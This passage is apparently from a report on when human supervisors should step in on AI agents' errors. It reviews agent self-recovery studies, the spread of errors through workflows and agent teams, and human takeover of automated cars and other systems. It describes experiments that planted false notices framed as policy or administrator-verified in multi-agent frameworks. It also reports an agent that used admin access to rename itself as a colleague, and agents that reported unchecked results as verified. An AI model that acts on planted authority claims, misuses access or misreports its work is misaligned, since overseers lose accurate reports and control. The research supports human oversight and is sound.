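| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 | Errors that had already sunk the task once | 23.7% and 21.7% |
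| Dokme and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol | Wrong changes to stored data, usually with no error message | 21% corrected, 16% fully recovered |

The lower figures don't show that newer models have become worse at recovering. Hu and colleagues included only errors that the agent had failed to overcome the first time. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of their tasks from a clean start, so only the tasks it found hardest remained. Dokme and colleagues mostly had models continue from another model's work. They also included errors that they had proved impossible to fix and others that they didn't know how to fix.

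Whether an agent corrects itself depends heavily on the type of error. When Hu and colleagues handed over control immediately after the error, the six models they tested recovered 48 times without help. Thirty-three of those errors were slips in execution, such as a wrong click or a typing mistake, and none were planning errors. A wrong click usually shows on the next screen, whereas a bad plan can produce a long series of normal-looking screens.

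Recovery also depends on the quality of the feedback. In *LH-Bench*, agents recovered from more than 85% of errors that came with a precise message, such as a compiler's, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration. The developer's wrong database address produced no error message, so neither figure fits her case well, but 17% is probably closer. At that rate, stepping in would have been the better choice under the basic rule even if the delay had added only a minute to the correction.

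Recovery also becomes harder the longer the agent continues after an error. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, had agents take over failed runs at different points. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over right after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. In the earlier calculation, the chance of recovery fell only because the easily fixed errors were corrected first. Bu and colleagues suggest that it also falls because the work has moved further from its goal and because the mistaken steps in the record mislead the agent. Hu and colleagues found no unaided recoveries by any model 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot showing the error was no longer in the agent's 20-screenshot memory.

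These studies also measured how much hints help. For the three strongest models in Hu and colleagues' study, recovery rose from 18.0% without help to 24.3% when the agent was told that there was an error, and to 36.8% when it was told where. In *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of errors with or without a notice that something was wrong, 27% when told which action was the error, and 43% when given a repair plan. Most of the other 11 models barely improved until they had the plan. A supervisor's pointed question may therefore not be enough.

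### Review without new information

The agents in these traces had no human help, but they did receive feedback from their surroundings, such as error messages and changed screens. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) examined a harder case, in which a model has only its own earlier answer to work from, and reported that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning this way.

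One possible explanation is that models lack the knowledge to spot their errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot measures how much less often a model corrects errors in its own answers than the same errors in users' messages. It is 0% if the model does equally well in both cases and 100% if it never corrects its own errors. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models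 could often have corrected themselves but didn't.

This explains only part of the problem. Tsui also took errors that models had made and missed in their own work and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may require knowledge the models lack.

Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers on several kinds of task. Revision worked best on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check. On these problems, Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

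Newer models also correct themselves unevenly. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations still held despite errors in a simulator, then reviewed their judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were beginning to find and fix errors in their own reasoning, which earlier models did poorly. But *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed only a very small share of these models' errors.

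When nothing ahead will expose the error, then, these results give a supervisor little reason to expect a recovery.

### The case for letting agents continue

Duan and colleagues conclude that supervisors should concentrate on errors from which the agent is unlikely to recover, and let it continue when recovery is likely. Many errors disappear within a few steps, so help may arrive after the agent has solved the problem. Stepping in may also interrupt a recovery.

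*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* supports the concern about interruption. It compares runs of the same household task from the same point, with and without a refresh, which gives the agent an up-to-date view of its surroundings. A refresh could make a failing run succeed, but it could also make a run fail that would have succeeded. Using refreshes selectively raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%. The agent ran on a small model, and an automatic refresh is much cruder than a person's correction. Still, the result shows that an intervention can do harm, whereas the basic rule assumes that it always works.

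ReInBench has no interventions to compare against, so it can't show whether waiting was better in any particular case. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the content of help matters as well as its timing, and they didn't test their recovery predictor, ReCoF, with real interventions.

A recovery in ReInBench also does not mean that the agent recovered before any harm occurred. An agent that emailed the wrong person and corrected the address 40 steps later could count as having recovered, though the recipient would already have read the email. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs step by step to see how long each error remained fixable. In nine runs, they could identify exactly when the error became impossible to fix, and each time it was when the agent took the erroneous action. In another 14, the error was still fixable when the run ended.

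## How an uncorrected error spreads through a workflow

In the basic rule, D is the damage that a delay adds. How fast D grows depends on what later steps, other agents and other people do with the mistaken result.

### One wrong address, five steps

Suppose that the second program in the database example uses the sales figures to order stock from suppliers, and that the developer never interrupts.

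| Step | What the agent does | Where the error goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the database address from the test file | Into the agent's record of the task |
| 2 | Writes the report script | Into the script, because the agent treats the address as settled |
| 3 | Writes automatic checks | Into the checks, which query the test database and pass |
| 4 | Sets up the stock-ordering program | Into another program, which now reads test data |
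| 5 | Runs the report at midnight | To the managers who read it and the suppliers who receive orders |

If she steps in after step 2, she has to redo two things, the address and the script. If she waits until after step 5, she has eight things to do: correct the address, the script, the checks and the settings, rerun the checks and the report, send the managers a correction, and cancel the orders. She also has to find out whether anyone has acted on the figures.

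The error spreads in several ways here. The agent reuses a wrong claim when it writes the script. The address then stays in the files, so a later step can go wrong even if the agent no longer has step 1 in its memory. The managers have not seen how the agent produced the output, but they use it, and so does the ordering program. The orders remain in effect even after she has corrected every file.

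The number of steps is only a rough guide to the damage. If the script, the checks and the settings had all read the address from one shared file, a single correction would have repaired all of them, even after step 5. A step that never used the address needs no repair. Most of the extra work in this example comes from step 5, so waiting from step 2 to step 4 adds much less work than waiting from step 4 to step 5.

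### Building on a wrong claim

A language model generates each new piece of text from the text before it, including its own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows how an early mistake can lead to more mistakes in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The study used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before giving reasons. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677.

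When Zhang and colleagues showed the models their false supporting claims in isolation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models often had the information needed to avoid the second error but made it anyway, apparently because it was consistent with the first. The researchers did not plant the first errors. Asking the models to reason before answering made wrong answers much less common, but when GPT-4 still got one wrong, it supported the answer with claims of this kind about 95% of the time.

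These models are long out of date, and the questions were chosen to make them commit to an answer too early. Results from longer tasks are also harder to interpret, because errors accumulate even if none of them causes another. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. To show that errors spread, researchers therefore have to show that a mistake makes later steps worse than they would otherwise have been.

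In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

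The Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

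This is good news for supervisors, but it applies only to new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Better reasoning at one step does not remove an error carried over from an earlier step. A thinking model that adds correctly to a wrong total still reports a wrong total, and a coding agent can write a faultless script that uses the wrong database address.

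Adding numbers is also much simpler than an agent's usual work. To see whether the effect occurs in that work, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. Agents appeared to repeat earlier mistakes or plan around them in roughly 20% of the failures on general research questions, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are estimates from reading the runs, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

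### From one agent to the next

Many systems divide a task among several agents and use one agent's output as another's input. A second agent might catch the first one's error or build on it, and two studies from 2026 appear to have opposite findings about which to expect.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks for teams of agents. In each, they planted a false statement in the first agent's standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the notice if it repeated or relied on it without explicitly rejecting it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, even in teams that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

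How fast the error spread depended on how the agents communicated. When each agent passed its work to the next, the error spread one agent at a time. When a coordinating agent distributed the work, the error reached all the others as soon as the coordinator accepted it. When all the agents shared their messages, the error reached nearly all of them within three rounds.

Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a simple formula. If an agent reads the output of k colleagues who have all adopted the error, its chance of adopting the error in that round is

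1 − (1 − β)ᵏ,

where β is the chance that any one of them passes it on. For teams that share all their messages, the value of β that best fitted the data was 0.37. One mistaken colleague then gives a 37% chance of adoption, and three give 75%. The formula treats the three as independent sources, which is how the error benefits from repetition: the agents may all be repeating the same notice, but each repetition gives the reader another chance to believe it.

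Where an error began mattered even more. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When it began with an ordinary worker, the rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A supervisor therefore has much less reason to wait when the coordinator makes the error.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased as models revised a text. They had chains of two or three models write and then revise short texts on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They broke each text into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last.

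The researchers also followed individual claims from one model to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Passed on with the error intact | 21.3% |
| Weakened, so that it was closer to the evidence | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct, but distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were the most common outcome, but some of the improvement came from deleting claims, and the models also lost some accurate material. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-model chains.

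The order of the models also exaggerates the decline in the headline figures. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA may have made fewer unsupported claims than the others regardless of its position in the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. The final score was about 0.33 when GPT-5.3 came last, compared with about 0.42 when it came first, so some of the decline was real.

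The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the agents faced different problems. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the models were revising a text on topics they knew about, and each could see the original request. A false claim about photosynthesis conflicts with much of what a model has learned, but a notice that a data source has moved contradicts nothing it knows, so agents working on a project have little reason to question it. The measures also differed, since one study tracked the spread of a single falsehood while the other averaged over every claim in a text, so that many small improvements could outweigh a serious error that survived.

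Xie and colleagues' own results support this explanation. In a later experiment, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead of a standing instruction. It ended up in the final product in at most 11.7% of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where the figure was 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Agents are evidently much better at filtering out unsupported errors than errors that come with authority.

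The wrong database address is more like the notice than the claim about photosynthesis, because it came from a real configuration file, looks like any other address, and contradicts nothing the agent learned in training. A second agent reviewing the script would probably not have helped unless it had also read the project notes.

### Errors in recorded runs

Experiments with planted errors show that errors can spread, but not what happens in ordinary failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, then followed it forward.

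They distinguish several patterns, three of which matter most here. In *contamination*, the agent keeps a wrong belief or result and uses it again, as with the wrong address in its record. In a *cascade*, one error influences several later events, as when the address spread into the script, the checks and the settings. *External impact* means consequences that remain even after someone restores the agent's own state, such as the orders to suppliers.

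Contamination appeared in 74 of the 95 runs and a cascade in 23. None showed external impact, but this is weak evidence about how common it is, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

The typical error began 18% of the way into the run and passed through five recorded links before it surfaced in the final output. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that failures in coding agents typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. A supervisor who has just noticed something odd may therefore be looking at an error that is many steps old. It makes sense for the supervisor to consider how far the error has spread before deciding whether to wait, but the moment of detection doesn't reveal this.

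In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned evidence they had received, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing that something was wrong did not help much either. An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs contained some response, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The typical new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. A supervisor could easily mistake such a change for the start of self-recovery, and should check whether the agent has also dropped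 the belief.

A supervisor's own correction can also miss the origin of an error. In 88 of the 95 runs, human annotators had already marked the step they considered decisive. Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin earlier in 37 of these, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Correcting only the marked step would have left that assumption in place. The researchers also judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and that the agent would have repeated it.

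All 95 runs were failures, so these results look worse than agents' performance in general. If a response had removed an error completely, the run might well have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model did the annotation, without a human check of its agreement. In the runs with a human label for the error's origin, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

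### Do errors come in clusters?

If errors cause further errors, a run that has just had an error should be more likely to have another. Yan and colleagues assume this clustering in their model of human takeover, and they looked for it in two sets of records.

The first dataset, AgentLogs, contains records of coding agents working on GitHub projects. Yan and colleagues identified incidents in 163 sessions from five projects and tested their predictions on 78 sessions containing 52 incidents. The second, ODCV-Bench, contains runs in which agents pursue a goal under competing constraints. The researchers used 950 runs, with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. For each dataset, they built one statistical model that used information about earlier incidents and one that didn't, then compared how well the two predicted data that wasn't used to build them.

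| Data | What the models predicted | Gain from knowing past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When incidents occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs | When they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a unit of predictive accuracy based on natural logarithms. A gain of 10 nats over the 52 incidents averages about 0.19 per incident, which means that the model with the history gave the observed events a likelihood about 21% higher for each incident. Knowing that an agent has just made an error therefore helps to predict the next one, but only modestly.

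Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They selected the AgentLogs sessions, their incident labels are provisional, and they moved to the larger test set after trying earlier versions of the analysis. The intervals don't account for those earlier attempts or for labeling mistakes. The recorded time of an incident may also be before anyone could have detected it, so a live supervisor might have less history to work from.

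Clustering doesn't prove that one error caused the next, either, because a difficult task can produce a series of unrelated mistakes. Yan and colleagues controlled for project and session age in one dataset, and for model and scenario in the other, but two sessions on the same project can still differ widely in difficulty.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined the factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the largest model, an unsupported claim was 2.85 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. When the analysis included only answers with both kinds of claim, which suggest that the model knew something about the topic, the ratio fell to 1.71 in the largest model and from 1.28 to 1.08 in the smallest. Much of the clustering of unsupported claims therefore came from hard topics, but some remained after the adjustment.

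A supervisor has reason to watch more closely after an error, whether that error causes others or is only a sign that the task is hard. Correcting it early prevents the later errors it would have caused, but not those that come from the difficulty of the task.

### Effects that outlast the repair

One released run shows that a small action by an agent can have a lasting effect. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

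Rolling an agent back and rerunning a step can also duplicate the step's effects. If the developer in the database example rolled the agent back to just before step 5 and ran the step again, the managers would receive a second report and the suppliers a second set of orders. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which the agent retried an action after its confirmation went missing and duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. A supervisor who waits until an error has left the system must therefore find out which actions have already taken effect before restarting anything.

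### What another minute costs

The experiments measure how far an error spreads, in claims, agents or steps. None of them measures how much extra work each minute of waiting adds to the eventual correction, which is what the supervisor needs to know.

Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring how an uncorrected error spreads. In a simulated software project, they intervened at round 2, 4 or 6 and found that an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of faulty material, respectively, had built up by then. But this count can only stay level or rise as the intervention comes later, so the increase is partly built into the measure. The interventions also went to different agents, two to an architect and one to a quality-assurance engineer. The count also doesn't show how long the material took to repair, which might be a few seconds for a repeated file name and hours for a mistaken design.

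Bu and colleagues found that agents taking over failed runs succeeded less often when they took over five steps late, but this doesn't measure how far the errors spread. The agent taking over was also another model. A person who understood the project might have been set back less by the delay, or might have needed longer to catch up.

A small model from Wang, Wen and colleagues shows how such losses could add up. At each step a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails for good with probability b, so the chance that an error eventually proves fatal is

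b / (r + b).

In their illustration, b is 5% and r is 25%, and one in six errors is fatal. If a supervisor's quick corrections account for most of r, and r falls to 5% when she holds back, half of all errors become fatal, even though the agent is no worse and each step is no more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the model treats every contaminated step alike, whereas in the database example almost all the danger was in the last step.

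Converting steps into minutes also requires an assumption about the agent's speed. The agent in the example took three steps in a little over three minutes, so each minute of waiting added roughly one file to correct. An agent that took a step every five seconds would have reached the same point in 15 seconds, less time than the developer needed to check the project notes.

To measure directly how delay affects repair time, researchers could plant the same error in many runs, have people step in after randomly chosen delays, and time the repairs. They would need to include both errors that stay in one file and errors that reach other people, and analyze them separately, because an average over both would not accurately describe either kind.

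## Experiments on when people take over from automation

Driving experiments provide some of the most precise evidence on how people hold back from intervening in automation, because cameras record what each driver does after a hazard appears. However, drivers have only seconds to decide, while the supervisor of an AI agent may have hours.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the automated car did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

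The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, had tried to keep the drivers involved. They trained 60 of the 76 in a classroom and gave the other 16 written instructions. They explained that the driver had to supervise throughout and that the automation had limits, including that it might not handle an object in the lane. During the drive, reminders appeared when drivers looked away for too long or too often. These kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes.

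Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed video of the same 76 drivers to find out when each of them reacted. The automation was partly simulated by a safety driver in the back seat. The table shows times before the car reached the object, and "typical" means the median driver.

| Time left | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 s | The object comes into view over a crest, 206 metres ahead |
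| 8 s | The vehicle in front hides it again |
| About 7.5 s | The typical driver shows a first sign of surprise |
| About 3 s | The vehicle in front changes lanes and the object reappears, 60 metres ahead |
| 1.9 s | The typical driver with low trust in the automation starts to steer |
| 1.1 s | The typical driver with high trust starts to steer |

The drivers who crashed generally took each action later than the others, or not at all. About a third never had a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

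Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who were free to let go (9 of 30, or 30%, compared with 12 of 46, or 26%), and they didn't start steering any earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that hands on the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.

### What the drivers expected

After the encounter, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 30 with medium or low trust did. Pipkorn and colleagues also summarise follow-up research on what the drivers had been thinking. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they hadn't realised that they needed to act or had realised it too late.

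Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the automation to deal with it.

An expectation mismatch differs slightly from delayed intervention. A supervisor who delays suspects that the system has gone wrong, whereas many of these drivers saw the problem on the road but seem not to have suspected that anything was wrong with the car. In terms of the basic rule, they took p, the chance that the system copes without help, to be practically 1. Someone that certain will wait however bad a crash would be, so making them look harder doesn't help unless they also become less certain. The instructions should have made these drivers less certain, but half an hour of faultless driving apparently had a stronger effect.

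Some of the drivers may still have noticed that something was wrong and held back. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object, but those with high trust started to steer 0.8 seconds later. Trust therefore seems to have delayed steering more than noticing. Late noticing may have contributed to the crashes too, because the high-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although this difference fell short of the study's threshold for statistical significance.

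An object grows in the driver's view as the car approaches it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a driver who expects the car to brake may tolerate more of this growth before acting.

The link with trust is weaker evidence than it looks. The drivers rated their trust after they had hit or missed the object, and those who crashed without intervening may have concluded from this that they had trusted the car. The groups also differed in attention. Another analysis of the same drivers found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. The obstacle was a bag or an inflatable car on a closed track, so some drivers may have felt little need to avoid it.

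Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) found similar behaviour in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study of 96 drivers of a car with steering assistance and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. When a slow vehicle suddenly came into view, several drivers did not brake and left it to the cruise control. Drivers whom the researchers had led to expect more of the steering system were more likely than the others to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, but they responded no faster or slower to the slow vehicle.

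In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first manoeuvre later than drivers who drove manually, and had less time left before a collision.

### When holding back was right

Not intervening can also be the correct choice. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, recruited 36 people to ride in a car that seemed to avoid obstacles by itself but was again driven by an experimenter in the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, they went to a test track, where the car met a cardboard box and either braked to a stop or swerved around it. Of the 34 drivers with available video, two intervened. About a third reached for the steering wheel, so most of those who got ready to act still let the car complete the maneuver.

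Intervening might have done harm. Britten and colleagues cite simulator research in which between 15.7% and 25.5% of drivers intervened while the car was braking hard for another vehicle, and some of these interventions led to collisions. Their own drivers also had less reason to intervene than those in the Volvo experiments, because the researchers had told them that they didn't need to watch the road in this mode and that the experimenter in the back could take control if necessary.

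From the driver's seat, the two situations look alike until the car reacts or fails to react, and a driver can use that difference. Britten's car was travelling at 20 metres per second and began its manoeuvre about 78 metres from the box, braking at about 0.3 g. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop, which is about 68 metres here. At 70 km/h, the top speed in the Volvo experiments, equally gentle braking would have taken about 64 metres, but the object reappeared only 60 metres ahead. By the time the drivers could see it clearly, it was too late for a gentle stop, and the car's failure to slow down was itself a sign that it hadn't responded. It could still have braked hard or swerved, but a driver who waited for that was using up the time needed to steer.

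The supervisor of an AI agent can reason in the same way by working out the latest moment at which the agent could start correcting itself and still recover in time. If the agent shows no sign of recovery by then, the supervisor has little reason to keep waiting.

### Trust after a failure

In a simulator study with 40 drivers, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested whether people become more careful after automation fails. The drivers could watch YouTube while the automation drove, and they rated their trust eight times during each drive of about 15 minutes. In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time.

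Drivers' trust fell immediately when the automation failed and later recovered completely. They watched the road more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected the extra vigilance to fade slowly. Whether the failures came early or late in the drive did not affect trust.

Whether the drivers relaxed too soon depends on what causes the failures. If a fault passes and has no bearing on the next one, they lost nothing by relaxing. But if faults cluster, as Yan and colleagues found in agent records, relaxing at once is risky. In the simulator, the second swerve came about five kilometres after the first.

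In Russell and colleagues' study, by contrast, drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more after the surprise on the test track, but their stated trust did not change significantly. Stated trust can therefore be a poor guide to how closely people are watching.

Ebinger and colleagues also compared an ordinary drive with a riskier one, which had heavy rain, slight swerves and a warning to participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove. On the riskier drive, people trusted the automation less, monitored it more and took over more often. This suggests that they were weighing the consequences of waiting and not just following a habit. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk, because the swerves also made the car look less reliable and the riskier drive always came second.

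### Waiting for a decline to reverse itself

Unlike a driver, who has no time to investigate, the supervisor of a slower process can find out more before acting, but the problem may grow in the meantime. *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) describes two experiments, with 20 students in each, on the choice between acting, gathering information and waiting.

The students watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness, which could fall from 100 to 0. One decline in three had a physical cause, such as dehydration, and ended in collapse unless the student gave the right treatment. The other declines were harmless and reversed on their own, at an average fitness of about 48. The students didn't know these proportions. They could ask for information about the cause, but this took time in the first experiment and cost money in the second.

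| Time for fitness to fall from 100 to 0 | Handled correctly, first experiment | Handled correctly, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 95% | 97% |
| 100 seconds | 88% | 87% |
| 50 seconds | 78% | 76% |

Most of the collapses happened because students started to investigate too late. In the first experiment, they asked their first question at about the same fitness level whether the decline was slow or fast, which left them much less time when it was fast. In the second, they started earlier in fast declines, but not early enough. Kerstholt calculated that students in the fastest condition would have lost an average of 0.17 guilders if they had checked at fitness levels of 75, 50 and 25, but they lost 1.18.

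Investigating too early could also fail. The students could take an exact measurement or use a cheaper option, asking the runner how she felt. Her answer revealed the problem only once her fitness had dropped below about 60. In the fastest condition of the first experiment, 35% of the collapses followed an early question that got a falsely reassuring answer. A supervisor runs a similar risk by asking an agent whether everything is all right before the error has had any visible effect.

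*Decision making in a dynamic situation* (Kerstholt, 1994) then varied how often declines reversed themselves. Thirty students each dealt with 90 declines, which ran from 100 to 0 in 8 to 25 seconds, much faster than before. The students knew the chance that a decline was harmless, which was 25%, 50% or 75% depending on their group. The higher the chance, the longer they waited before acting. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

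| Chance that a decline was harmless | Share of real problems that ended in collapse | Collapses per 100 declines, real and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 17% | 8.5 |
| 75% | 31% | 7.8 |

Real problems were a third as common in the group with mostly harmless declines as in the group with mostly real ones, yet about as many runners collapsed because the longer waits offset the benefit of having fewer real problems. With only 30 students, the similarity in collapses may be partly luck, but supervisors of AI agents could face the same problem. If an agent gets better at correcting itself and its supervisor waits longer as a result, the errors it can't correct become more likely to do damage.

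The students' patience was partly reasonable, because they paid for every question and waiting saved them from paying to investigate harmless declines. But Kerstholt found that the students who met mostly harmless declines made less accurate diagnoses and worked more slowly once they had the information. Saving money doesn't explain these results, and Kerstholt suggests that the students may have been bored and put in less effort.

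Practice may not be enough to correct poor timing. Kerstholt (1994), in *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie* ("The effect of training on the selection of a decision strategy"), found that training without instructions on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy, though it did help them combine information under time pressure.

### Too busy with the first fault

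People can also leave a problem alone because they are working on another one. Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel (1994), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, asked 24 students from a maritime college to supervise a simulated ship's navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo. The students had to request information and diagnose the cause of a fault before they could correct it, and sometimes several faults occurred at once. They generally dealt with the faults one after another and stopped monitoring the other systems while they were diagnosing, which researchers call cognitive lockup.

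According to the 1996 journal version of *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, the students could stabilise a second fault to gain more time for the diagnosis. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010) report in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* that most of them did not do this.

Mioch and colleagues describe later experiments, with simulated fires on a ship, in which people noticed a second fire but put out the first one before turning to it. The more they had already invested in a task, the more likely they were to stay with it. This could explain the delay even if they didn't believe the second fire would burn out by itself. Similarly, the student's failure to attend to the second fault doesn't show that the student was hoping it would go away.

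### The controllers' double bind

Kerstholt's students could be sure which treatment would work, but in air traffic control it can be unclear whether there is a problem, who is handling it and what an intervention would do. Dekker and Woods studied a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would practise management by exception, leaving traffic alone unless something abnormal happened.

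Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a disturbance in the process itself, such as two aircraft getting too close. It becomes an exception only if the people or machines in charge are not handling it well, or soon won't be. For an AI agent, a failed test is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the agent can't deal with it, which is harder to judge than whether the test failed.

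No such traffic system existed, so the researchers created an incident on paper. They gave the proposed rules and a set of radar pictures to a group of four working controllers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, a flight dispatcher and a pilot. In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude was no longer visible on the radar. The group discussed what to do, without a time limit.

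They first tried to work out where the aircraft would go, and disagreed. It might land at the nearest suitable airport, or carry on to its home base. Then they considered one intervention after another, each milder than the last:

- One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and waste airspace.
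- The pilots could announce every manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would be unable to take in so many messages.
- The controllers could direct only the aircraft at the front. But they would not know what the aircraft behind was going to do, and might steer one into another's path.
- They could warn everyone about the silent aircraft, but they could not say what it was going to do.

Finally one of them asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another said the other pilots would have a better view of the aircraft than the controllers did.

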